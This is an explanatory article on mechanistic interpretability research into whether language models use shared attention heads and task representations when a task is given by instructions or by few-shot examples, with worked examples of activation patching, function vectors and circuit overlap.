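# Do language models use the same internal mechanism when a task is elicited differently?

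## What would it mean for a model to use the same mechanism?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. People get it to do a task by writing a prompt. *Elicitation* is the way a prompt gets a model to perform a task, and most tasks can be elicited with many different prompts. For the task of naming a country's capital, an *instruction prompt* describes the task without giving examples: "Map a country to its capital: Egypt". A *few-shot prompt* gives worked examples (*demonstrations*) without a description: "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:". A multiple-choice prompt lists options, such as A. Tunis, B. Cairo and C. Amman, and the model answers with a letter. A prompt can also include a request to reason first, so that the model writes a *chain of thought*, perhaps a sentence or two about Egypt's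 cities, before the answer.

A capable model answers Cairo each time, by choosing B in the multiple-choice case. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) open *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* with almost exactly the first two of these prompts and note that the two prompts share only the final query. Is the mechanism inside the model also the same across prompts, as the answer is?

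Outputs alone cannot show whether the mechanism is the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) demonstrates this with the toy task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or it can count to check for duplicates, since ten numbers drawn from ten values with no repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva hand-built six networks, four that sort and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. All 600 variants got at least 96% of cases right, but comparing their internal states separated the sorting methods from the counting ones. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the different sorting methods averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting methods.

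*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural study, which treats the model as a black box and records its inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the computation in between. It defines a *mechanism* as the organisation of internal states and transformations that together produce a behaviour.

Sun and Toneva compare separate networks, whereas the Egypt prompts all go through one network with fixed weights. Performing a task specified in the prompt, with no change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. Every layer runs on every prompt, so in a trivial sense the mechanism is always the same. The interesting question is which parts of the network affect the answer under each prompt, and what information they carry.

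### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Pythia-1.4b, a small model that interpretability researchers often use, has 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

Each layer has two kinds of component. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each earlier token and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current one. Pythia-1.4b has 16 heads in every layer, 384 in all. An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Researchers often find factual recall in the MLP blocks and information routing in the heads.

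Neither kind of component replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. If h₀ is the vector for a token at the start, then after L layers

h_L = h₀ + (sum of all attention outputs up to layer L) + (sum of all MLP outputs up to layer L),

leaving out some rescaling. There is one such stream for each token position. At the last position of the prompt, the model converts the final total into a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and from the logits into probabilities. For the instruction prompt, something has to bring "capital" and "Egypt" together at that last position so that "Cairo" gets the highest score.

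Because a head's contribution is one term in a sum, an experimenter can remove it or replace it with another, then run the rest of the network.

### Ablation and activation patching

In *ablation*, the experimenter removes one head's contribution by overwriting its output with zeros as the model runs on the instruction prompt, then checks whether the logit for "Cairo" drops. A less disruptive version replaces the output with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a head. Neither version shows why a head matters. The logit could drop because the head carries the word "Egypt" or because it detects that the text is English.

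*Activation patching* replaces an internal state with one from another run, and the choice of the other run makes it more precise. On the Egypt example it goes like this:

1. Run the model on "Map a country to its capital: Egypt" and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on "Map a country to its currency: Egypt", where the right answer is "pound".
3. Run the currency prompt again, but overwrite one head's output at the last token with the saved output from the capital prompt.
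4. Compare the logits of "Cairo" and "pound" with those from the first two runs.

As an invented example, suppose the logit of "Cairo" minus the logit of "pound" is +6 on the capital prompt and −2 on the currency prompt, and patching one head brings it to +2. That patch has moved the value by 4 of the 8 points that separate the two prompts. Patching only measures the effect of what differs between the prompts. Both contain "Egypt", so this experiment can't detect components that only handle the country. Finding those would require keeping "capital" and changing "Egypt" to "Japan".

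The direction of patching also matters. Patching from the working run into the other one tests whether a state is *sufficient* to restore the answer, while patching the other way tests whether the state is *necessary* to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. If two heads each carry "capital" and either is enough, knocking out one changes nothing, but restoring one restores the answer. If the model needs both, knocking out one loses the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Real models have the first kind of redundancy, with backup heads that compensate when the usual head fails. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups recovered about 70% of the loss.

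Comparing prompts can be misleading. An attention head could be essential under the instruction but seem unused under the demonstrations, even though it does the same thing both times, only because the demonstrations give the model another way to do the task.

The four Egypt prompts differ in length, so their tokens do not line up. Davidson and colleagues therefore record each head's output at the final token, which every prompt has.

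### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

An attention head rarely performs a task alone. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the direct pathways between them as edges. A *circuit* is a small part of that graph that can reproduce the model's behaviour on a task when the experimenter ablates the rest.

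How well it reproduces the behaviour is the circuit's *faithfulness*:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the baseline with the circuit ablated as well. In the patching example, with replacement states from the currency prompt, the full model scores +6 and the baseline scores −2 because all its states now favour "pound". If the circuit alone scores +4, then f = (4 + 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.75.

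A faithfulness score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the baseline, but scores can fall outside that range. In Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition that scored 0.92 on addition. The same circuit scored −0.17, below the baseline, on a different task, recalling which object the prompt had placed in which box. The formula applies directly to elicitation, since a researcher can find a circuit with instruction prompts and then compute its faithfulness on few-shot prompts. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that the scores change with the method of ablation.

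Another way to compare two circuits is by their *Jaccard overlap*, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the instruction circuit has 10 edges, the few-shot circuit has 8, and 6 appear in both, the overlap is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6) = 0.5. The measure penalises differences in size, so a 40-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.4 with it.

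### Three stages that can come apart

The mechanism for naming a capital has at least three parts: detecting the task, representing it and executing it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish these parts in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*.

The Egypt prompts differ most obviously in *working out the task*. The instruction contains the word "capital", but with the few-shot prompt the model has to infer the relation from the example pairs. Those pairs are ambiguous, because Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are also the largest cities in their countries. So is Cairo, which means a model that took the task to be naming the largest city would still answer correctly.

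*Representing the task* means having an internal state that encodes which task to do, as distinct from the answer. This state should be much the same whether the prompt asks about Egypt or Japan, but should differ between asking for a capital and asking for a currency. One candidate is the function vector, a sum of average attention-head outputs that can trigger a task when added to another run. Yang and colleagues study another candidate, which they find by translating a head's output directly into vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of head 25 in layer 16 on a capital prompt translates into words such as "cities" and "towns", but not the answer "Tokyo".

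*Carrying out the task* is the step from the country to its capital. Yang and colleagues describe retrieval heads that pull out things associated with the subject (such as Tokyo, Japanese and kimonos for Japan) and suggest that the task representation narrows these down to the one the prompt calls for. A multiple-choice item adds a step, since the model must also get from Cairo to the letter B. If the model has already written "Cairo" in a chain of thought, the last step could be plain copying.

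Different elicitations might therefore take separate routes into one common task representation, or they might just as well form separate representations that feed the same retrieval heads. Counting shared heads across the whole model would show partial overlap in both cases, so it could not distinguish them. A transformer also need not keep the stages in separate components, so the division into stages is a working hypothesis about the model.

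### Three senses of "same"

Suppose we have settled on a stage. "Same" can still mean three things, and each has its own test.

In the loosest sense, a model uses the same mechanism when *the same components are active*. The experimenter finds the heads or edges that matter under each prompt and measures the overlap. But components are general-purpose. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reported that in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI model, the circuits for two different tasks, one about who receives an object and one about the colours of objects, share about 78% of their attention heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that two tasks will share a head even if they use different features inside it. In its case study on Llama-3.2-3B, one of the shared heads gave 7.9 times more attention to the start-of-text token than to the body of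 the prompt, so sharing that head is little evidence of common reasoning. And the head that produces "cities" for capitals produces "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

A raw overlap figure means little on its own. For a "yes" in this sense, two elicitations of one task should overlap clearly more than different tasks do. Their overlap should also come close to that between two searches using the same kind of prompt, which can itself be low. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits behind a simple copying task, using sets of words that ranged from rare to common. In Pythia-1.4b, the circuits from two searches had a Jaccard overlap of 0.39 when the words were of similar frequency and 0.37 when they were of different frequency. The 0.37 is close to the same-frequency figure, though on its own it would look like strong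 evidence for two mechanisms.

A second sense is that *the representations are similar*, meaning that the vectors at some layer, or at the output of some head, point the same way under both prompts. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. It can be high even when the tasks differ. If the first number of a two-number state encodes "this is about Egypt" and the second encodes the task, +1 for capital and −1 for currency, then the states (10, 1) and (10, −1) stand for different tasks but have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity can also be near 0 when the task is encoded identically. If the first two numbers of a three-number state describe the format of the prompt and the third encodes the task, then (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a similarity of 0.01, yet any later head that uses only the third number gets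 the same signal from both.

Two networks can also compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, showed this exactly for networks with two linear layers, where the output is W₂W₁x and the internal representation is W₁x. Multiplying W₁ on the left by any invertible matrix Q and W₂ on the right by Q⁻¹ changes the representation to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged. They used this kind of freedom to arrange a network's internal states in the shape of an elephant without affecting its answers. Conversely, changing W₂ while keeping W₁ fixed changes the function but not the representation. These comparisons are between networks with different weights. Two prompts in one model share all later layers, which leaves less room for arbitrary recoding, but different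 later attention heads can still use different parts of the same vector.

A convincing "yes" in the second sense therefore requires comparing different tasks as well as different formats. The capital-task states produced by instructions and by demonstrations should resemble each other more than either resembles a currency-task state produced by a prompt of the same format. Otherwise, the similarity may come from the shared input, Egypt, or from the prompt format.

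In the third and most demanding sense, two elicitations use the same mechanism if *a state from one run has the same effect in another*. Activation patching across elicitations tests this. Yang and colleagues patch head outputs from instruction prompts, and separately from few-shot prompts, into a bare prompt, "Japan:", which gives no hint of the task. They then measure how much each patch raises accuracy on capitals. They average the outputs over many prompts so that the patch carries the task rather than a particular city. Otherwise, a patch near the last layer would succeed almost automatically, because the state there already contains the answer. As a control, they patch in states from a related task, such as naming currencies. If those raised accuracy just as much, the patch would be helping in some general way rather than conveying the task.

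The answer here is "yes" only if the two sources have about the same effect and the control has much less. Even then, the result shows only that later parts of the model *can* use a state taken from another prompt. The model may still work out the task differently for each prompt when it produces that state.

Two prompts can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The head that gives "cities" for one task and "companies" for another passes the first test and fails the second. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues do the reverse. They overlap poorly, but in the four larger of the five models tested, moving a state from a run on rare words into a run on common words, or vice versa, steered the output to the corresponding answer at least 94% of the time. Those states carry the answer, so this is evidence more about the last stage than about the first two.

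The tests can also detect when the mechanisms differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant copying an answer from the prompt and the other meant ignoring the prompt and using a memorised table. In six of these models, ablation first confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The same search procedure then found circuits that differed in both their edges and what they could do.

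## How does a model work out a task from examples?

Researchers have studied the mechanism behind few-shot prompting in more detail than that of any other form of elicitation, so it is the natural baseline for comparison. For example, given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, France: Paris, Egypt:", the model has to infer the relation between the paired items and apply it to Egypt in a single pass through its layers.

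### Early accounts: induction heads and task vectors

The first influential proposal, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), was about copying. The paper studied attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an *induction head* raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers. The first copies information about the previous token into each token's representation. The second, the induction head itself, uses this information to attend to a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and raises the probability that the attended token comes next. To identify such heads, Olsson and colleagues showed models a random sequence of tokens twice, so that memorised phrases couldn't help, and checked where each head attended and which logits it raised.

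Literal copying would not produce Egypt's capital. The prompt ends in a colon, and the earlier colons precede Tokyo, Santiago and Paris, so an induction head would promote those three, which are capitals but wrong answers. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models have induction heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, and that these might account for most in-context learning. They called their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large ones. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, not by accuracy on tasks.

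Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed a different picture, in which the model compresses the demonstrations into one vector and then applies that vector to the query. If S is the set of demonstrations and x the query, then

output = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S).

Here A stands for the early layers, which turn the demonstrations S into a *task vector* θ, and f for the later layers, which use θ without using S directly. To test this, Hendel and colleagues ran the demonstrations with a dummy query, such as Peru, and saved the residual stream at the last token of a middle layer. They then ran the real query without demonstrations and replaced the residual stream at the same position with the saved vector. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompting, while the query alone reached 10–20%.

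"In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors" also tested what happens when the task vector conflicts with the examples in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the patched-in vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On two simpler tasks, one with letters and one with lists, the model followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. But a task vector is the whole residual stream at one position, so it contains everything the model has computed there, and the experiment does not show which components put the task into it.

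### Deriving a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task to particular attention heads. Their derivation has four steps.

1. **Average each head's output.** Collect N few-shot prompts p₁, …, p_N for a task t that the model answers correctly. Record the output a_j of every head j at the last token and average it:

   ā_j(t) = (1/N) · [a_j(p₁) + … + a_j(p_N)]

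   As before, averaging keeps the task and drops the particular country.

2. **Make an uninformative prompt.** Shuffle the example labels, as in "Japan: Santiago, Chile: Paris, France: Tokyo, Egypt:". The words and layout stay, but the pairing no longer shows the relation.

3. **Score each head.** Run the shuffled prompt p̃, overwrite one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer y rises. This is the head's *causal indirect effect*:

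   CIE_j(p̃) = P(y | p̃, with a_j replaced by ā_j(t)) − P(y | p̃)

   Averaging over the shuffled prompts of each task, and then over tasks, gives the head's average indirect effect, AIE_j.

4. **Sum the top heads.** Take the set H of heads with the highest AIE and add up their average outputs on the task. The sum is the *function vector*:

   v_t = Σ ā_j(t), over all heads j in H

This example uses invented numbers and a model with three heads whose outputs have only two components. On three successful capital prompts, head 1 outputs (2.2, 0.4), (1.9, 0.7) and (1.9, 0.4), which average to (2.0, 0.5). On the shuffled prompt, the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10. Replacing head 1's output with this average raises the probability to 0.34, so head 1's effect is 0.24. The other entries are calculated the same way.

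| Head (invented) | Average output on capitals | Effect on capitals | Effect on currencies | AIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 3 | (0.3, 4.0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Keeping heads 1 and 2 gives a capital vector of (2.0, 0.5) + (1.0, −0.5) = (3.0, 0.0). Head 3 has the largest output but is left out because restoring it has no effect on the answer. The currency vector would be the sum of the same two heads' average outputs on currency prompts. The experimenter adds the capital vector to the residual stream of a bare prompt such as "Japan:" about a third of the way up the network, and the remaining layers then run as usual.

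In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues summed the outputs of the top ten heads to form the function vector. Adding this vector to a bare query raised accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where they summed 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. When the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream was added instead, with no selection of heads, accuracy was only 9.5%.

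Shuffled prompts had a much higher baseline, 39.1% in GPT-J, because even shuffled examples show that the answer should be a city or a past-tense verb. The causal indirect effect therefore favours heads that carry the relation between input and output, which shuffling destroys. An instruction prompt has no labels to shuffle, so extracting a function vector from one requires a different uninformative baseline.

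Function vectors contain some information about likely answers. Decoding the capital vector into vocabulary gives Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. But when Todd and colleagues built new vectors to match only the top 100 decoded words, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms. The original vectors also worked outside the prompts they came from. Given "When you think of Netherlands,", GPT-J wrote about tulips and windmills, but with the capital vector added, it wrote about Amsterdam. Across 20 other few-shot templates, which changed prefixes and separators but not the form of the answer, the vectors averaged 40.0% accuracy on bare queries, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points.

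### What the vector does, and what it leaves out

A function vector triggers a computation that later layers perform, so adding it near the end of the network has little effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) shows this dependence in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, using two abstract patterns, ABA and ABB. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86%. When nine later retrieval heads were ablated, accuracy with the same vector was only 13%. In terms of the three stages, the vector represents the task and other heads carry it out.

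The model also has to combine several examples into one vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a separate vector for each demonstration by preventing the last token from attending to the other demonstrations. A weighted sum of these vectors matched the full prompt's function vector with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. More informative examples get more weight. In prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the function vector heads attended more to the clear ones, and did so more strongly when examples could exchange information with each other. For the capital task, that would mean giving extra weight to a pair like "Australia: Canberra", which rules out the largest-city reading.

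One vector is not always enough. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), task vectors perform near chance on tasks whose examples mix a mapping with its inverse, although ordinary few-shot prompting often still works. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reported that patching one position never transferred the task, even when a probe (a simple classifier trained on internal states) could read the task there perfectly. Patching many positions at once transferred it 96% of the time. According to the paper, averaging over prompts collects information that any single prompt spreads across its tokens. That could explain why function vectors work, but Hendel and colleagues successfully patched a single position with a vector from a single prompt, and this disagreement is unresolved.

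### Which heads does few-shot accuracy depend on?

By 2023, separate evidence supported two candidate mechanisms, induction heads and function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function vector score, the causal indirect effect described above. They then ablated the top 1% to 20% of heads by one score or the other and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. None of these tasks had been used to choose the function vector heads.

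The top induction heads and the top function vector heads barely overlap. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores are still correlated, and the top function vector heads typically rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. This correlation had misled earlier work. Ablating all the top induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating random heads did. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the induction heads that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell only about as much as it did with random ablation. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

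The older measure gave a different ranking. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token more than ablating function vector heads did. So Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt were partly studying different abilities, though both called them in-context learning.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no function vector heads became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps models develop the more abstract function vector mechanism.

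The comparison slightly favored function vector heads, because they were selected for restoring correct few-shot answers, whereas induction heads were selected for their attention to random tokens. Using new tasks for the ablations prevents leakage from particular tasks, but heads selected for causal effect still have an advantage over heads selected for an attention pattern.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) offers another explanation for why induction heads matter. It separates heads that recognise the set of possible labels from heads that pick the right one. In Llama 3 8B, on classification tasks, the strongest induction heads overlapped mainly with the heads that recognise the set of labels. Removing induction heads would then hurt performance because the model would be less able to identify the possible answers. This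 is consistent with the Egypt prompt, where an induction head promotes cities but not Cairo.

Function vector heads do not fully explain how models work out a task from examples either. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used examples of addition in which every sum was one too high. The model followed this rule 86% of the time. Ablating six heads reduced this to 0%, and the model did ordinary addition with perfect accuracy instead. None of the six was a function vector head. Training also affects which heads a model relies on. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) ran similar ablations on models at the 3-billion-parameter scale. Models that had grown by duplicating layers, or that applied the same layers repeatedly, relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, though function vector heads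 remained important in all of them.

### A circuit for arbitrary labels

Knowing which heads are important does not explain how they work together. In April 2026, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* noted that no one had found a circuit implementing latent task representations in large language models. That November, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traced one from the demonstrations to the answer for a narrow task, labelling short sentences with arbitrary words. For example, a complaint about a restaurant might be labelled "bar" and a description of a pleasant evening "foo". The model can't have memorised this mapping, so it has to infer it from the prompt.

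The circuit works like a small lookup table. Each label token in the prompt acts as a *slot* that holds a *value*, which is the label itself, and a *key*, which is the class of the sentence before it. For example, the slot after the complaint holds the value "bar" and the key "negative". To label the query, the model works out the query's class, finds the slots with a matching key and copies their value.

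Gao and Gao used two patching experiments to separate key from value. They measured the *margin*, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). A margin of 2 nats means the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one. In the first experiment, they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, which reverses the right answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the attention values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of the effect. In the second experiment, they kept the labels the same and replaced one sentence with one of the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the attention keys at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35 nats of that drop. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed almost nothing.

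Several groups of heads build and use the table:

- **Writer heads**, about twenty in the middle layers, attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the slot. None carries more than 5% of the effect.
- **Reader heads**, about ninety in the upper layers, attend from the query to the slots with a matching key and collect the labels. Ablating twenty of them cost 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads cost nothing.
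- **Brake heads**, about two dozen, push against the label that appeared most recently. Ablating them nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

A *gate* controls whether the readers attend to the slots. An attention head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to retrieve still has to attend somewhere, and the readers default to the first token of the prompt. Early heads detect whether any label has occurred twice. If one has, a signal at the query position shifts the readers' attention from the first token to the slots. In one Qwen reader, 91% of the attention went to the first token when no label repeated. Adding the gate signal by hand cut this to 37%.

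The main results held in three models from different developers, though the effect sizes differed. In the table, the "twin" is the same prompt with the class of one sentence flipped.

| Model | Margin change, all states from the twin | Margin change, only twenty readers' outputs from the twin | Margin change, gate signal added where no label repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −1.80 | −1.08 | +0.58 |
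| SmolLM3-3B | −2.05 | −2.16 | +0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.92 | −0.86 | +0.92 |

The first two columns of numbers are for rare-word labels. For the last column, Gao and Gao also ablated the heads that detect repeats. Twenty readers account for 60% of the effect in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3 and 45% in Llama. Other links were less consistent. Ablating the repeat detectors shifted the gate signal in all three models, but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen. Even in Qwen, only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect went through the queries of the twenty readers, and the rest went through routes that Gao and Gao could not identify.

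They also tested whether the circuit was sufficient. They kept 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads at the query position and replaced the output of the others. This gave a larger margin than the intact model's, because many of the replaced heads had been reducing the margin. Keeping a random set of 189 heads did worse than the intact model. All heads stayed active at the earlier positions, so the experiment tested whether the circuit was sufficient to read the slots, but not whether it was sufficient to build them.

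This lookup seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, since the readers are in effect induction heads that match a sentence's class instead of a literal token. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ. A model has already stored the fact that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, so the examples only need to indicate which stored relation to use, and a single vector can do that. But the model has no stored link between complaints and "bar", so it must look up the label in the prompt. If so, few-shot prompting covers at least two mechanisms, and the result of comparing it with instructions depends on which kind of task is used.

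This circuit also can't learn every distinction from examples. Rules about a word's third letter, or about whether its length was odd or even, never became usable keys, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The model did not represent those properties in a simple form at the query. When Gao and Gao wrote in the missing key by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%.

Most of this work used base models, which have only learned to predict text. Deployed models are also trained to follow instructions, so Gao and Gao tested the same 189 heads in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, without searching for new ones. With arbitrary labels, those heads alone still did at least as well as the full model. With meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", Gao and Gao could split the margin into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the meaning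 of the words. Instruction tuning made both parts about 2.5 times larger and left their ratio nearly unchanged, and the 189 heads preserved 79% of the part that follows the demonstrations. In this one model, tuning strengthened the existing circuit rather than replacing it.

However, the tuned model was still given demonstrations. Gao and Gao say their account does not cover instruction prompts, and a prompt such as "Map a country to its capital: Egypt" has no example labels that could serve as slots.

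## Do instructions and examples recruit the same attention heads?

Todd and colleagues' method for finding function vector heads relies on shuffling example labels, but an instruction such as "Map a country to its capital: Egypt" has no labels to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues devised other ways to make an instruction uninformative. This let them rank a model's attention heads once with instruction prompts and once with few-shot prompts, and compare the two lists.

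### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

Most of the original derivation carries over. What differs is the source of the prompts and the uninformative baseline.

Davidson and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, write the instructions. They showed it input-output pairs for each task and asked for ten instructions that would help a smaller model, repeating this 20 times for short instructions and 20 times for longer ones. For the capital task, the short instructions included "Map country names to their capitals" and "Identify the administrative center". One of the long ones asked for the city where a country's president or monarch usually lives and works. For each model and task, they kept the five instructions with the highest accuracy and averaged the heads' outputs over 100 successful prompts, 20 per instruction.

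The uninformative prompt keeps the query but replaces the instruction with other text. A head's causal indirect effect is again the rise in the probability of the right answer, this time when the experimenter replaces the head's output on this prompt with its average output under real instructions. Davidson and colleagues made the replacement text in three ways, always roughly matching the real instruction's length and its probability under the model. The examples replace the instruction "Country to capital city correlation".

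| Kind of replacement | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable tokens | Sampled from the model itself, token by token | "ields Plug AD Allman" |
| Real text | Openings of Wikipedia passages | "A major German defensive position" |
| Another task's instruction | The instructions written for the other tasks | "English to German dictionary lookup" |

The first two kinds of replacement give no hint that there is a task, so a head could score well on them just by signalling that there is one. The third, an instruction for another task, already gives that signal, so a head has to convey something specific to capitals to score well. Davidson and colleagues found that the top heads varied little across the three kinds of replacement and the two instruction lengths, so they averaged the scores over all six combinations.

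However, none of the three baselines is equivalent to shuffling labels. Shuffled examples still show the type of answer expected, but random tokens and Wikipedia text don't, so the instruction search can pick up heads that only supply the answer type. Some of the difference between the two lists of heads may therefore come from what each baseline leaves out.

The experiments covered 50 tasks, including capitals, currencies, antonyms, translation, past tenses and picking the first word in a list. Davidson and colleagues dropped a few classification tasks, such as labelling the topic of a news story, because short instructions often failed to specify which labels to use. Gao and Gao found their lookup circuit in this kind of task. The remaining tasks mostly use relations the model has already stored. The 12 models were base and post-trained versions of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters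 and four versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

### How well instruction vectors work

Davidson and colleagues built each vector from the top 20 heads and added it to the residual stream a third of the way up the network. With no instruction or examples, the models answered fewer than 20% of queries correctly. Adding the instruction vector raised accuracy to above 50% in the best models. Real instructions worked much better. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.7% on queries alone and 85.1% with its five best instructions, so the vector leaves out much of what the instruction provides.

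This surprised Davidson and colleagues. People can phrase an instruction in so many ways that the researchers had thought the model would probably spread its representation over too many heads for 20 to be enough.

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B was an exception, with a weak effect at the standard depth, layer 11 of 32. Its instruction vector worked best at layer 15 and its few-shot vector at layer 8. In the post-trained version, both vectors worked best at layer 14.

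The vectors' performance also depended on the setting. Few-shot vectors did well on few-shot prompts with shuffled labels, the setting used to find them, and instruction vectors did well on bare queries. Each type did worse in the other's setting, and the instruction vectors' performance dropped more. A shuffled prompt contains ten misleading pairs, and the search for instruction heads didn't include a test of whether a head could override them.

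### How many heads do the two lists share?

In Llama-3.2-3B, 7 of the top 20 heads were on both lists, compared with only 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. The counts were the same for the base and post-trained versions of each model.

To judge these numbers, we need to know how many heads two unrelated lists would share. If both lists have k heads drawn at random from a model with N heads, then each head on the first list has a probability of k/N of being on the second, and the expected overlap is

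k × (k/N) = k²/N.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 1,024, or about 0.4 heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads (28 layers of 24), so the expected overlap is about 0.6.

| Model | Heads in the model | Shared heads expected by chance | Shared heads found | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.6 | 7 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.11 |

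The two lists are mostly distinct. They share seven heads in the 3B model (35% of each list) and four in the 8B model (20%). That is still at least ten times the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists would share seven or more heads in the 3B model less than once in a million draws, and four or more in the 8B model about once in 2,400.

Comparing the overlap with random draws from the whole model makes it look more surprising than it is, because heads that carry task information cluster in certain layers. If only a third of the layers contained plausible candidates, the expected overlap would triple, to about 1.2 heads in the 8B model and 1.8 in the 3B model. The observed overlaps are still well above these values.

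The more important comparison is with the overlap between two searches that use the same kind of prompt. Davidson and colleagues saw little variation between their six instruction conditions, which suggests that this overlap would be high for instructions. But those conditions reused the same task data, and the team ran each setting with only one random seed because repeating thousands of experiments was impractical, so it is uncertain how much disagreement chance alone produces.

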